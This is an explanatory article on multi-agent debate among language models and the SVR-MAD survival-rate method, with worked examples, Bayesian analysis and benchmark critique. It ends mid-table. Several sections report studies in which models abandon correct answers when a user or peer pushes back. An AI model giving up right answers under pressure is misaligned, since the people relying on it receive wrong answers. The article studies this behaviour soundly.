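# Using debate outcomes to estimate which model's answer to trust

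## Choosing one answer when language models disagree

Multi-agent debate is a procedure for getting a single answer from several language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each participant answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After one or more rounds, a rule determines the final answer. The participants can be different models or copies of one model. Copies can disagree because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twice can produce different reasoning and a different answer.

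Disagreement is normal even when every model is good. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, starts from the classical result that a majority of independent, competent voters becomes more reliable as voters join, and points out that visible dissent also becomes more likely. If five independent advisers each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, but all five agree only about a third of the time. If individual accuracy is below 80%, a large enough panel is more likely to contain dissent than to have a correct majority. Anyone who consults several models will therefore often have to decide which side of a split to trust.

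### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described an early and influential version of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They first had each copy of a model solve the problem independently. They then added the other copies' responses to each copy's prompt, asked it to update its answer using them as additional advice, and repeated this step. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds.

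In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems, which Agent 2 found at once. Agent 1 muddled the algebra, guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. After reading Agent 2's solution, Agent 1 corrected the rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. After reading Agent 2's solution again, it answered 595. Agent 2 read both of Agent 1's wrong answers and stayed at 595.

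An agent is one participant in a debate; the term does not imply planning or tool use here, as it often does elsewhere in AI. A challenge is one exchange in which an agent reads the answer and reasoning of an agent that disagrees with it, then answers again. The agent that answers again is the receiver, and the other is the challenger. If the receiver keeps its answer, the outcome is a retention; if it changes its answer, the outcome is a revision. The treasure-chest debate contains four challenges.

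| Round | Receiver | Challenger's answer | Receiver's answer, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent 1 | 595 | 225, then 560 | Revision |
| 2 | Agent 2 | 225 | 595, then 595 | Retention |
| 3 | Agent 1 | 595 | 560, then 595 | Revision |
| 3 | Agent 2 | 560 | 595, then 595 | Retention |

Agent 1's first revision went from one wrong answer to another, so a revision is not the same thing as a correction.

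In a debate between two agents, each agent sees one rival solution per round. With three or more agents, Du and colleagues showed each agent all the other responses at once, which makes it impossible to tell which response changed its answer. Counting individual challenges therefore requires pairwise exchanges. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) uses them because its method scores an agent by how often its answer survives a challenge.

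Debate helped in the original experiments, which used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single copy of the model was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among copies 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, a single copy scored 77%, voting 81%, and debate 85%, though the margins of error for voting and debate overlap. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

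### Ways of picking the final answer

Debate often ends in agreement, but not always, and the agreed answer can be wrong, so the designer still has to specify who decides and how. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies published from 2023 to 2025. In 52.3% of the debate designs, the agents decide collectively. In 39.1%, a judge decides, usually another model that reads the debate and rules on it. The rest combine the two or do something less standard. Among the 97 designs with a definite rule for reaching the answer, the share using each rule was as follows.

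| Rule | How it works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer that most agents give wins | 46.4% |
| Consensus | Agents continue until they agree, usually up to a limit on rounds | 20.6% |
| Argument evaluation | A judge weighs the arguments and writes the verdict | 13.4% |
| Scoring | Agents or judges give the candidate answers points or ranks | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | Some agents' votes count for more than others' | 5.2% |
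| Average | The system takes the mean of numerical answers | 4.1% |

Majority voting's popularity is weak evidence that it is the best rule, since Motger and colleagues concluded that the field had settled on its usual design by convention, with few systematic comparisons. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran one of the controlled tests in *Voting or Consensus?*, changing only the decision rule between debates. Their consensus rules required more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents to converge on one solution, while their voting rules kept several solutions until a final ballot. Voting performed 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus performed 2.8% better on knowledge tasks.

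The reasoning figure averages very different results, though. With a small Llama model, voting scored 54.8% on a set of murder mysteries and consensus scored 28.4%, but on multistep yes-or-no questions they scored 58.6% and 58.4%. Model size also seems to matter. In *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate designs for legal reasoning, consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more. Voting did clearly better with models of around 8 billion, which tended to adopt whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated.

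In the treasure-chest example, a vote on the opening answers is tied, with one for 225 and one for 595. A weighted vote could break the tie if there were a reason to give one agent more weight. Motger and colleagues found designs that weight agents by their confidence and by their consistency across rounds. Only consistency requires a debate, since confidence is available before one starts.

### Signs of correctness available before debate

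A prior signal is any sign, available before the first challenge, that an answer is right. Jiang and colleagues study three: the lowest token log-likelihood, perplexity, and self-reported confidence.

Two of these come from the way a model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. This is zero if the model was certain, and more negative the less likely the token was. The lowest token log-likelihood of a response is the lowest of these values across its tokens. The idea is that one uncertain step can make a whole solution wrong.

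Perplexity averages over the whole response instead. For a response of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₘ)/m),

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

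Perplexity and the lowest token log-likelihood can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a rival answer has four tokens at 0.5 each. The rival ranks higher by lowest log-likelihood, because its least likely token has probability 0.5 rather than 0.1, but the first answer has the better (lower) perplexity, 1.92 compared with 2.

Self-reported confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Obtaining it requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, so for many commercial models it is the only one of the three available to an outsider.

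Debate systems already use such signals to save money. Chen, Song and colleagues (*Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, 2025) let an agent leave before the debate starts if its token probabilities indicate enough confidence. They found that one fixed cut-off for all models worked poorly, probably because models have vocabularies of different sizes, and a blind guess over a larger vocabulary gives each token a lower probability. They therefore use a cut-off that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The same problem affects any comparison of raw token scores between two different models.

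It is also hard to say in general which signal is best. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four question sets and held each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probabilities. They then measured each signal's AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored 0.702. The token score was 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. A study could therefore accurately report either signal as better, depending on which text it used. Jiang and colleagues report that all three prior signals get much worse on hard questions, which is their main reason for using debate outcomes.

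### Bayes' rule in odds form

Jiang and colleagues call their method "Bayesian-inspired", after the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines them, the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

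posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before and after a new observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The Alignment Forum tutorial *introduction to bayes rule odds form* gives a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A test comes up positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive result, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A positive result is still more likely to be false than true because the disease is uncommon. A test that was positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would also give 43%, since only the ratio between the two rates matters.

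In a debate, the hypothesis is that a particular answer is right, and the test is a challenge to that answer. An agent keeping its answer raises the odds that the answer is right only if agents keep right answers more often than wrong ones. If they keep both equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however firmly the agent defended its answer.

### The answer, the agent's accuracy and the agent's firmness

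Three quantities are easy to confuse: the probability that a particular answer is right, the agent's accuracy over many questions, and the agent's tendency to keep its answers.

The treasure-chest debate shows the difference between an agent's overall accuracy and the probability that a particular answer is correct. Both agents were copies of one model, so they had the same long-run accuracy, about 77% on grade-school problems when a copy worked alone. Yet one copy's first answer was right and the other's was wrong. If we know nothing else about an answer, 77% is a sensible starting estimate of the probability that it is correct. But once the two copies disagree, that estimate can't hold for both answers, since at most one of them is correct.

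Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how firmly models hold to right answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option. In a fresh session they asked a model the question, and if it answered correctly they showed it the argument and asked again. Across seven models, the share of right answers abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in accuracy do not explain this range. A question counted only if the model first answered it correctly and there was a usable counterargument. That held for 83% of questions with Qwen3.5-35B and 80% with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, yet the Llama model abandoned 75.8% of its right answers, more than four times Qwen's share.

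These figures are incomplete because Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers. A model that rarely flips in their test might have good judgement, or it might stick to every answer, including wrong ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make a similar objection to the usual practice of giving each model a single flip rate, which counts correcting a wrong answer the same as giving up a right one. Among the eleven recent commercial models they tested, one reworked its arithmetic under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written working.

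A model's firmness also depends on how it is challenged and prompted. Huang and Zhang tested gpt-5-mini on moral questions and found that when a user fairly confidently asserted the opposite verdict, the model changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in a control without pressure. When the user made a hedged objection that named no verdict, the increase was only 4.7 points. Du and colleagues made their agents more stubborn by rewording the prompt, and the debates then ran longer and ended in better answers.

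A model's self-reported confidence seems to partly measure how firmly it will stand by an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models to answer questions and rate their confidence in words, and later let them either commit to each answer or withdraw it and say "I don't know". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. In every test, they predicted the decision to commit or withdraw better, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities did not consistently predict that decision better than they predicted correctness. Withdrawing an answer unprompted is not quite the same as giving way to a rival's argument, so the finding may not carry over fully to debate. If it does, an agent's high confidence and its later refusal to change its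 answer are less independent as evidence than they appear, since both may reflect the same readiness to stand by its first answer.

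## The survival-rate rule and its test results

An agent's confidence may partly measure how firmly it will stand by an answer. SVR-MAD, the method of Jiang and colleagues, instead measures that firmness directly by challenging agents and counting how often they keep their answers. The counts determine which answer the system returns and which agent it challenges next, so it can stop as soon as one answer has held up well enough. Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the work that debate requires. In a full round among six agents, each agent reads five rival solutions, for a total of 30 readings, and the prompts grow longer with every round.

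### The survival rate

Suppose an agent has been the receiver in D challenges, with r retentions and c revisions. Its survival rate is

SVR = (r − c)/D = 2r/D − 1.

The two forms are equal because c = D − r. An agent that always keeps its answer has a survival rate of 1, one that keeps it half the time has a rate of 0, and one that never keeps it has a rate of −1. After two challenges, the rate can only be 1, 0 or −1.

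The rate does not account for how many challenges an agent has faced. An agent that has survived its only challenge has the same score as one that has survived five out of five. The rate also does not account for what the agent changed its answer to, so switching from one wrong answer to another lowers the score as much as giving up a right one.

To count retentions, the system also has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for other kinds. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem whose answer, (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), can also be written as "all real numbers except −4". If a receiver switched between these forms during a challenge, a crude text comparison would record a revision. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems with short answers and on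 multiple-choice questions, where such mistakes are fairly easy to avoid. For essays or computer programs, someone would first have to decide what counts as keeping an answer.

Jiang and colleagues treat signals from before the debate as priors and debate outcomes as "posterior-style evidence". Under their posterior-dominant rule, an agent's score is its prior signal until its first challenge, and from then on depends only on its survival rate. An agent that started with 95% confidence and one that started with 55% therefore both have a score of 0 once each has kept its answer in one of two challenges. In Bayes' rule, by contrast, the prior odds remain a factor however much evidence arrives. Whether dropping the prior so early is wise depends on how informative a few challenges are.

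### The procedure

The method works as follows.

1. Every agent answers the question alone, and its prior signal becomes its starting score.
2. The agent with the highest score becomes the receiver.
3. The system finds the agents that disagree with the receiver and picks up to S of them, taking those with the highest scores. Each one challenges the receiver.
4. The system updates r, c and D for the receiver and sets its score to its survival rate.
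5. If the receiver's record meets the acceptance threshold, the system returns its answer. If not, the system goes back to step 2.
6. If the budget of challenges runs out before any answer passes, the system takes a majority vote.

The budget for a question is S(k + m) challenges, where k is the number of distinct opening answers and m is the number of agents that gave the most common one. According to Jiang and colleagues, the first term covers testing one representative of each answer, and the second covers testing every agent in the largest group.

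With six agents, k + m can only be 5, 6 or 7. It is 5 when the agents split three against three or into three pairs, and 7 when, for example, five agents agree and one dissents. The budget is 10 to 14 challenges if S is 2, and 15 to 21 if S is 3, which is roughly enough to give every agent one turn as receiver.

One round of ordinary debate among six agents produces six new answers, each written after reading five rival solutions. Using the whole budget of twelve pairwise challenges produces twelve new answers, each written after reading one rival solution. That is less reading but twice as much writing, so the method's savings depend on accepting an answer well before the budget runs out.

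### A worked example

Suppose six copies of a model answer a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 18. The prior signal is stated confidence, S is 2, and the system accepts an answer once the agent has kept it through at least two challenges without revising it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent | Opening answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.80 |
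| 3 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.90 |

The agents gave three distinct answers, and three agents gave the most common one, so the budget is 2 × (3 + 3) = 12 challenges. A majority vote on the opening answers would return the wrong answer, 12, and so would trusting the most confident agent.

Agent 1 has the highest score and becomes the first receiver. Agents 4, 5 and 6 disagree with it, and the two with the highest scores, 6 and 4, challenge it. Agent 1 keeps its answer of 12 after reading Agent 6's solution but changes it to 18 after reading Agent 4's, and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.

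Agent 6 now has the highest score, 0.90. It debates its strongest opponents, Agents 4 and 2, and gives up its answer of 20 both times. Agent 4, at 0.85, is the next receiver, and Agents 2 and 3 challenge it. Agent 4 keeps its answer of 18 against both, so the system returns 18.

| Turn | Receiver | Challengers | r | c | D | Receiver's new score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 (12) | 6 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Continue |
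| 2 | Agent 6 (20) | 4 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | Continue |
| 3 | Agent 4 (18) | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Accept 18 |

The whole process took six challenges, half the budget. Agents 2, 3 and 5 never had to defend their answers.

A small change would have produced the wrong result. If Agent 1 had also kept its answer against Agent 4, the system would have accepted 12 after two challenges, before any test showed that Agent 4 could also defend its answer.

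### Adding to the score or replacing it

The description of SVR-MAD is inconsistent. In the text, the survival rate replaces the agent's earlier score, as in the example above, but the pseudocode adds the two together.

Adding the survival rate to an agent's confidence, instead of replacing the confidence with it, would have changed the second turn of the example. After its first two challenges, Agent 1 had a confidence of 0.95 and a survival rate of 0. Addition would leave its score at 0.95, still the highest of the six. Unless the program excluded it some other way, the system would make Agent 1 the receiver again, even though its one revision already prevents it from being accepted. With replacement, Agent 1 drops below every agent that has not yet been challenged, so the system chooses a different receiver.

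Replacement also creates a problem of scale, because it compares the survival rates of some agents with the prior signals of others. Stated confidence runs from 0 to 1, so it fits reasonably well beside a survival rate, which runs from −1 to 1, but raw log-likelihoods can fall below −1. If the least likely token in an answer had a probability of 5%, its log-likelihood would be about −3. An unchallenged agent with that score would rank below an agent that had failed every challenge, whose score is −1, so the system would keep returning to agents that had already failed. Raw perplexity has the opposite problem, since it is never below 1 and lower values are better. An implementation that uses either signal has to convert it to a suitable scale first, for example by using one divided by perplexity, which lies between 0 and 1.

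Both choices affect the order in which agents take the acceptance test. Since the first agent to pass wins, the order can determine which answer is selected. Neither choice affects the test itself, which depends only on r and c.

### What an answer needs to win

The general form of SVR-MAD accepts an answer when its score passes an adjustable threshold. In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues used a strict version that required the agent to have a 100% survival rate against at least C challengers. They set C to 2 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and to 3 for DeepSeek's open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 because its copies disagreed on more questions. They set S equal to C for both models, so a receiver could win in a single turn.

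Under this version, one revision disqualifies an agent for the rest of the question. An agent that keeps its answer in four out of five challenges has a survival rate of 0.6 and can never get back to 1, while an agent that keeps its answer in both of its first two challenges wins immediately. Survival rates between −1 and 1 therefore only help decide which agent is challenged next and which one challenges it.

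An accepted answer is also always one of the opening answers, because the agent that gave it has never changed its answer. If every agent starts with a wrong answer, as in some of Du and colleagues' debates, SVR-MAD can reach the right answer only through the final vote, and only if that vote counts the agents' revised answers.

The posterior-dominant rule removes the prior signal from an agent's score after the first challenge, but the signal still has some influence because it decides which agent goes first. If a right agent and a wrong agent would both survive their challenges, the one with the higher prior signal wins.

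Raising C makes the test harder for both right and wrong answers to pass. Suppose agents keep right answers in 80% of challenges and wrong answers in 50%, and the outcomes of different challenges are independent. A right answer then survives two challenges 64% of the time, and a wrong one 25%. With three challenges, the figures are 51% and 12.5%. The stricter test halves the share of wrong answers that pass, but nearly half of the right ones fail, which leaves more questions to later turns or to the vote.

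The requirement may also put large majorities at a disadvantage. Suppose five agents agree and one dissents, the C challengers must be different agents, and everyone keeps their opening answer. Each member of the majority then has only one opponent, too few if C is 2 or 3. The dissenter has five possible challengers and can win by surviving two or three of them. With C at 3, a majority of four has the same problem, because its members have only two opponents each. In these cases, the majority's answer can win only through the final vote, after the minority has had its chance to pass. A program could avoid this by lowering C when there are too few opponents, or by letting agents that have changed their answers act as new challengers.

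### The questions and models in the tests

Jiang and colleagues ran six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, and separately six copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, on two sets of questions. They generated responses with a good deal of randomness, which helps copies of the same model disagree. They limited each response to 16,384 tokens and used medium reasoning effort, because at higher levels the models often hit the limit before answering.

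The first set was IMO-AnswerBench, which Luong and colleagues built from 400 competition problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The problems range in difficulty from below the International Mathematical Olympiad to its hardest questions. Experts chose problems with short, easily checked answers, then reworded them or changed their numbers so that models could not just recall published solutions. In Luong and colleagues' tests in August and September 2025, DeepSeek V3, an earlier version of one of the models in the debate tests, got 37.0% right. The best result was 80.0%, from a special version of Google's Gemini.

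Models have improved a great deal since then. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* leaderboard listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max at 89.8%. Six copies of a model that strong would agree on many more problems, so debate would have fewer chances to help.

The second set was a filtered group of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions written by academics and other experts. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. The organisers first tested every proposed question on several leading models and kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

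For each model and question set, Jiang and colleagues removed the questions on which all six copies gave the same opening answer. That left between 267 and 299 questions in each of the four settings. On IMO-AnswerBench, they dropped between 101 and 133 of the 400 problems. This makes sense for comparing ways of handling disagreement, since there is nothing to challenge when all the copies agree. But it means the accuracy figures can't be compared with ordinary benchmark scores, and differences between methods look larger than they would on the full set. For example, a four-question lead is about 1.5 percentage points on 270 questions but 1 point on all 400.

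On HLE, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 21.4%, close to the 20% that blind guessing among five options would score. The HLE results are therefore a weak test of whether survival rates can pick out right answers on hard questions, because there may often be no well-founded right answer among the six.

### Accuracy and cost

The baselines included a majority vote over the six opening answers and three other methods that limit the amount of debate:

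- GroupDebate divides the agents into smaller groups. Jiang and colleagues used two groups of three.
- S²-MAD identifies agents with the same or similar views and cuts out communication between them.
- SID-ET is the early-exit part of the method by Chen and colleagues, with one agent's lowest token log-likelihood as the signal for skipping the debate. If the debate goes ahead, every agent reads every other agent's answer.

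SVR-MAD was at least as accurate as the best rival debate method in all four settings, and it used 38% to 61% fewer tokens. Its accuracy lead was tiny, at about two, one, four and zero questions in the four settings.

Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. SVR-MAD's largest lead was four questions, so the strongest case for it is that the methods differed on only four questions and it got all of them right. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of either method winning all four.

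Combining the results from all settings still gives only weak evidence that SVR-MAD is better than its rivals. Its total lead is about seven questions out of more than a thousand. If the methods had differed on 37 questions and SVR-MAD had won 22 of them, 37 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

The same uncertainty applies to the claim that SVR-MAD matches its rivals. If two equally good methods differ on 28 questions out of 280, chance alone would typically put one of them about five questions ahead, or nearly 2 percentage points. The tests therefore can't rule out that SVR-MAD is slightly less accurate than its rivals. The savings, which are the main result, are much too large to depend on a few questions.

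SID-ET's accuracy and token use depend on how many questions its designer lets skip the debate. Jiang and colleagues started by skipping 90% of questions and lowered the share in steps of ten percentage points until SID-ET either matched SVR-MAD's accuracy or used more tokens than SVR-MAD. They ended up skipping 60% of the IMO-AnswerBench questions and 70% of the HLE questions with GPT-OSS-120B, and 50% and 60% with DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the settings they tried beat SVR-MAD on both accuracy and token use. The procedure compares the two methods fairly at about the same token use, but it does not show how accurate SID-ET could become if it debated more questions.

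### A vote with more samples

The majority vote in these tests counted only six answers, while the debate methods generated more text after their first answers. Those extra tokens could have been used to generate more independent answers for the vote. In the worked example above, SVR-MAD generated twelve responses, six at the start and six after challenges, and the last six also involved reading a rival's solution. With the same number of tokens, the system could have held a vote among at least twelve answers.

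Other researchers have found that equalising compute matters when comparing debates with votes. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) compares votes with debates among three agents over three rounds. Such a debate produces nine answers, but the agents also use compute to read each other's work, so the votes got more than nine samples to make up the difference. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, only the paper's own debate method, which prunes the debate as it runs, then beat a vote that drew on all three models.

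*Remember and Reweight* (2026) compared debate with voting at the same sampling budget. Voting was the strongest baseline with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, while ordinary debate was the strongest with two other small models. A new debate method that adds a memory of past experience did best with all three. Debate can therefore beat voting with the same sampling budget, but a win over six votes is not enough to show that SVR-MAD does.

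### Errors in the answer keys

A lead of one or two questions also depends on the answer key being right, which is doubtful for HLE. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from AI models. They passed 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. They classed the remaining 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle whether the questions and answers were valid.

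Some revisions changed only the published explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Others changed the question or the answer, and scores on those questions rose sharply. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the revised questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text questions. These two gains imply that about a quarter of the text questions had a revision to the question or answer. If the rate is similar in the multiple-choice subset that Jiang and colleagues used, about 70 of their questions in each HLE setting are affected, while the leads in those settings are at most four questions.

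Errors in the answer key are especially harmful to a test of survival rates, because when an agent keeps the right answer through every challenge, the result is scored as a failure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with a refined set of 1,000 questions.

Marking is more reliable on IMO-AnswerBench. Luong and colleagues used a Gemini model to compare answers with the key, and its marks differed from those of human graders on nine of 800 solutions. At that rate, a test with 280 questions would contain about three marking errors.

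### Replacing the survival rate with confidence after debate

Jiang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They kept the procedure for choosing receivers and challengers but replaced the survival rate with a different score. After each challenge, they measured the receiver's lowest token log-likelihood, perplexity or stated confidence in its new response. They averaged the chosen measure over all the receiver's challenges.

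They ran this test only with GPT-OSS-120B. For each score, they varied the acceptance threshold so that the system accepted between 10% and 90% of answers, and recorded accuracy and token use at each point. The survival rate did best on both question sets. The table gives its lead over the best alternative as a number of questions, calculated from the range of 267 to 299 questions per setting.

| Comparison | IMO-AnswerBench | HLE |
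|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy reached | 3.37 points (9 or 10 questions) | 1.13 points (about 3 questions) |
| Accuracy at the same token cost | 8.75 points (23 to 26 questions) | 2.25 points (6 or 7 questions) |

The mathematics results are the strongest evidence that the survival rate itself, rather than the procedure around it, is useful. The lead in mathematics at equal cost is several times larger than any of SVR-MAD's leads over rival debate methods. The HLE differences are small enough to be due to chance.

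A plausible reason for the survival rate's advantage is that an agent's confidence after a challenge refers to whatever answer it now gives. Suppose one agent abandons its answer and reports 90% confidence in the new one, while another keeps its answer and reports 80%. Averaging confidence ranks the first agent higher, even though it gave up the answer being tested. The survival rate gives the first agent −1 and the second 1.

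The ablation compares survival rates with confidence measured after debate, each used alone. A score that kept the agent's prior signal and adjusted it for each retention or revision, as Bayes' rule would require, might do better still, but the ablation does not test one.

### Settings that remain open

Several of the method's settings are rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues describe the budget formula as a simple rule that worked well, and leave a more principled one to future work. They also chose C and S separately for each model after seeing how often its copies disagreed on the test questions. This did not require knowing the correct answers, but it gives little guidance on setting C and S for a new model or a mixture of models. All six agents in every test were copies of one model, so the experiments do not show what happens when some agents are naturally more stubborn than others.

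Jiang and colleagues also did not test every version of the rival methods. They did not try GroupDebate with three groups of two, which uses less computation but which its designers had found less accurate than two groups of three. The version with two groups of three was already less accurate than SVR-MAD in every setting. They also left out the second half of Chen and colleagues' method, which shortens the messages between agents by using the model's internal attention scores, a measure of which tokens it draws on most. Calculating these scores required too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. SVR-MAD reduces the number of exchanges, so a system could in principle combine it with shorter messages to reduce the computation per exchange as well.

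## When keeping an answer is evidence that it is right

SVR-MAD raises an agent's score when the agent keeps its answer under challenge. Jiang and colleagues state that this assumes agents with sound reasoning are more likely to keep their answers than agents without it. Bayes' rule lets us express that assumption exactly and calculate how much each outcome should count.

Let a be the probability that an agent keeps a right answer under challenge, and b the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Keeping the opening answer multiplies the odds that it is right by a/b, and revising it multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). So keeping the answer raises the odds, and revising it lowers them, only if a is larger than b. If b is larger, keeping the answer is evidence that it is wrong.

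### The weight of a retention and of a revision

Suppose a model keeps its original answer after a debate 80% of the time when that answer is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Keeping the answer then multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and revising it multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the odds start even, the probability that the original answer is right rises to 62% when the model keeps it and falls to 29% when the model revises it.

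Retentions and revisions are easier to compare using logarithms, because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. A retention adds 0.47 to the log-odds that an answer is right and a revision subtracts 0.92, so one revision cancels about two retentions. The survival rate gives them equal weight. An agent with one of each scores 0, the midpoint of the scale, although the probability that its answer is right has dropped from 50% to 39%. An agent with two retentions and one revision scores 0.33, which looks favourable, but the probability that its answer is right is 51%, almost the same as at the start.

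Equal weights are right only if a/b equals (1 − b)/(1 − a). That rearranges to

(a − b)(1 − a − b) = 0,

which has two solutions. Either a equals b and the outcomes mean nothing, or a equals 1 − b, so that agents keep right answers exactly as often as they give up wrong ones.

| a | b | Retention multiplies odds by | Revision multiplies odds by | From 50%, after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
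| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 61% |

Revising an answer is stronger evidence than keeping it when a + b is greater than 1, as it is for agents that keep most of their answers, and weaker evidence when a + b is less than 1.

The survival rate divides by the number of challenges, but Bayes' rule does not, even when a = 1 − b. In that case, the log-odds change by (r − c) log(a/b). With keep-rates of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the survival rate is 1 whether an answer survives one challenge out of one or five out of five, but Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 in the first case and by 1,024 in the second. The second figure assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of repeated challenges.

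The weighting matters less in the strict version of SVR-MAD, where a single revision already rules an agent out.

### Right and wrong challengers

If a question has one right answer, an agent that holds it can only meet wrong challengers. An agent with a wrong answer may meet a right challenger or one that has made a different mistake. Its keep-rate b therefore blends two rates:

b = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₂,

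where q is the share of its challengers that are right, b₁ is its keep-rate against those, and b₂ is its keep-rate against wrong ones.

Suppose b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is 0.7. With q at one half, b is still 0.5. The receiver keeps its answer 80% of the time if it is right, 30% if the challenger is right, and 70% if both are wrong. A retention is therefore fairly strong evidence that the receiver is right rather than the challenger, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but it barely favors the receiver being right over both being wrong, with a ratio of 1.14. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, a retention raises the chance that the receiver is right from 33% to 44%, lowers the challenger's chance to 17%, and raises the chance that both are wrong to 39%.

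Keeping an answer against a weak challenger is very little evidence that the answer is right. If the receiver has a 40% chance of being right and the challenger only 5%, keeping its answer raises the receiver's chance to 44%.

Agents with wrong answers often have no peer that could correct them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and studied the ones on which the copies disagreed. Among wrong agents that kept their answers when asked to reconsider alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with the right answer.

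SVR-MAD tries to make its challenges hard by choosing high-scoring opponents, but those scores start out as prior signals, which are least reliable on hard questions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong agents can survive weak arguments, and suggest that a higher acceptance threshold would partly help. It would not help much in the example above, because three retentions in a row against wrong challengers raise the odds that the receiver is right, rather than everyone being wrong, by a factor of only 1.5.

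A persuasive challenger is not necessarily better, because it may also talk agents out of right answers. In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues presented the right option to a model as its own previous answer, then showed it one peer backing a particular wrong option. They used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed prone to this kind of mistake, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary debate.

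| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it |
|---|---|---|
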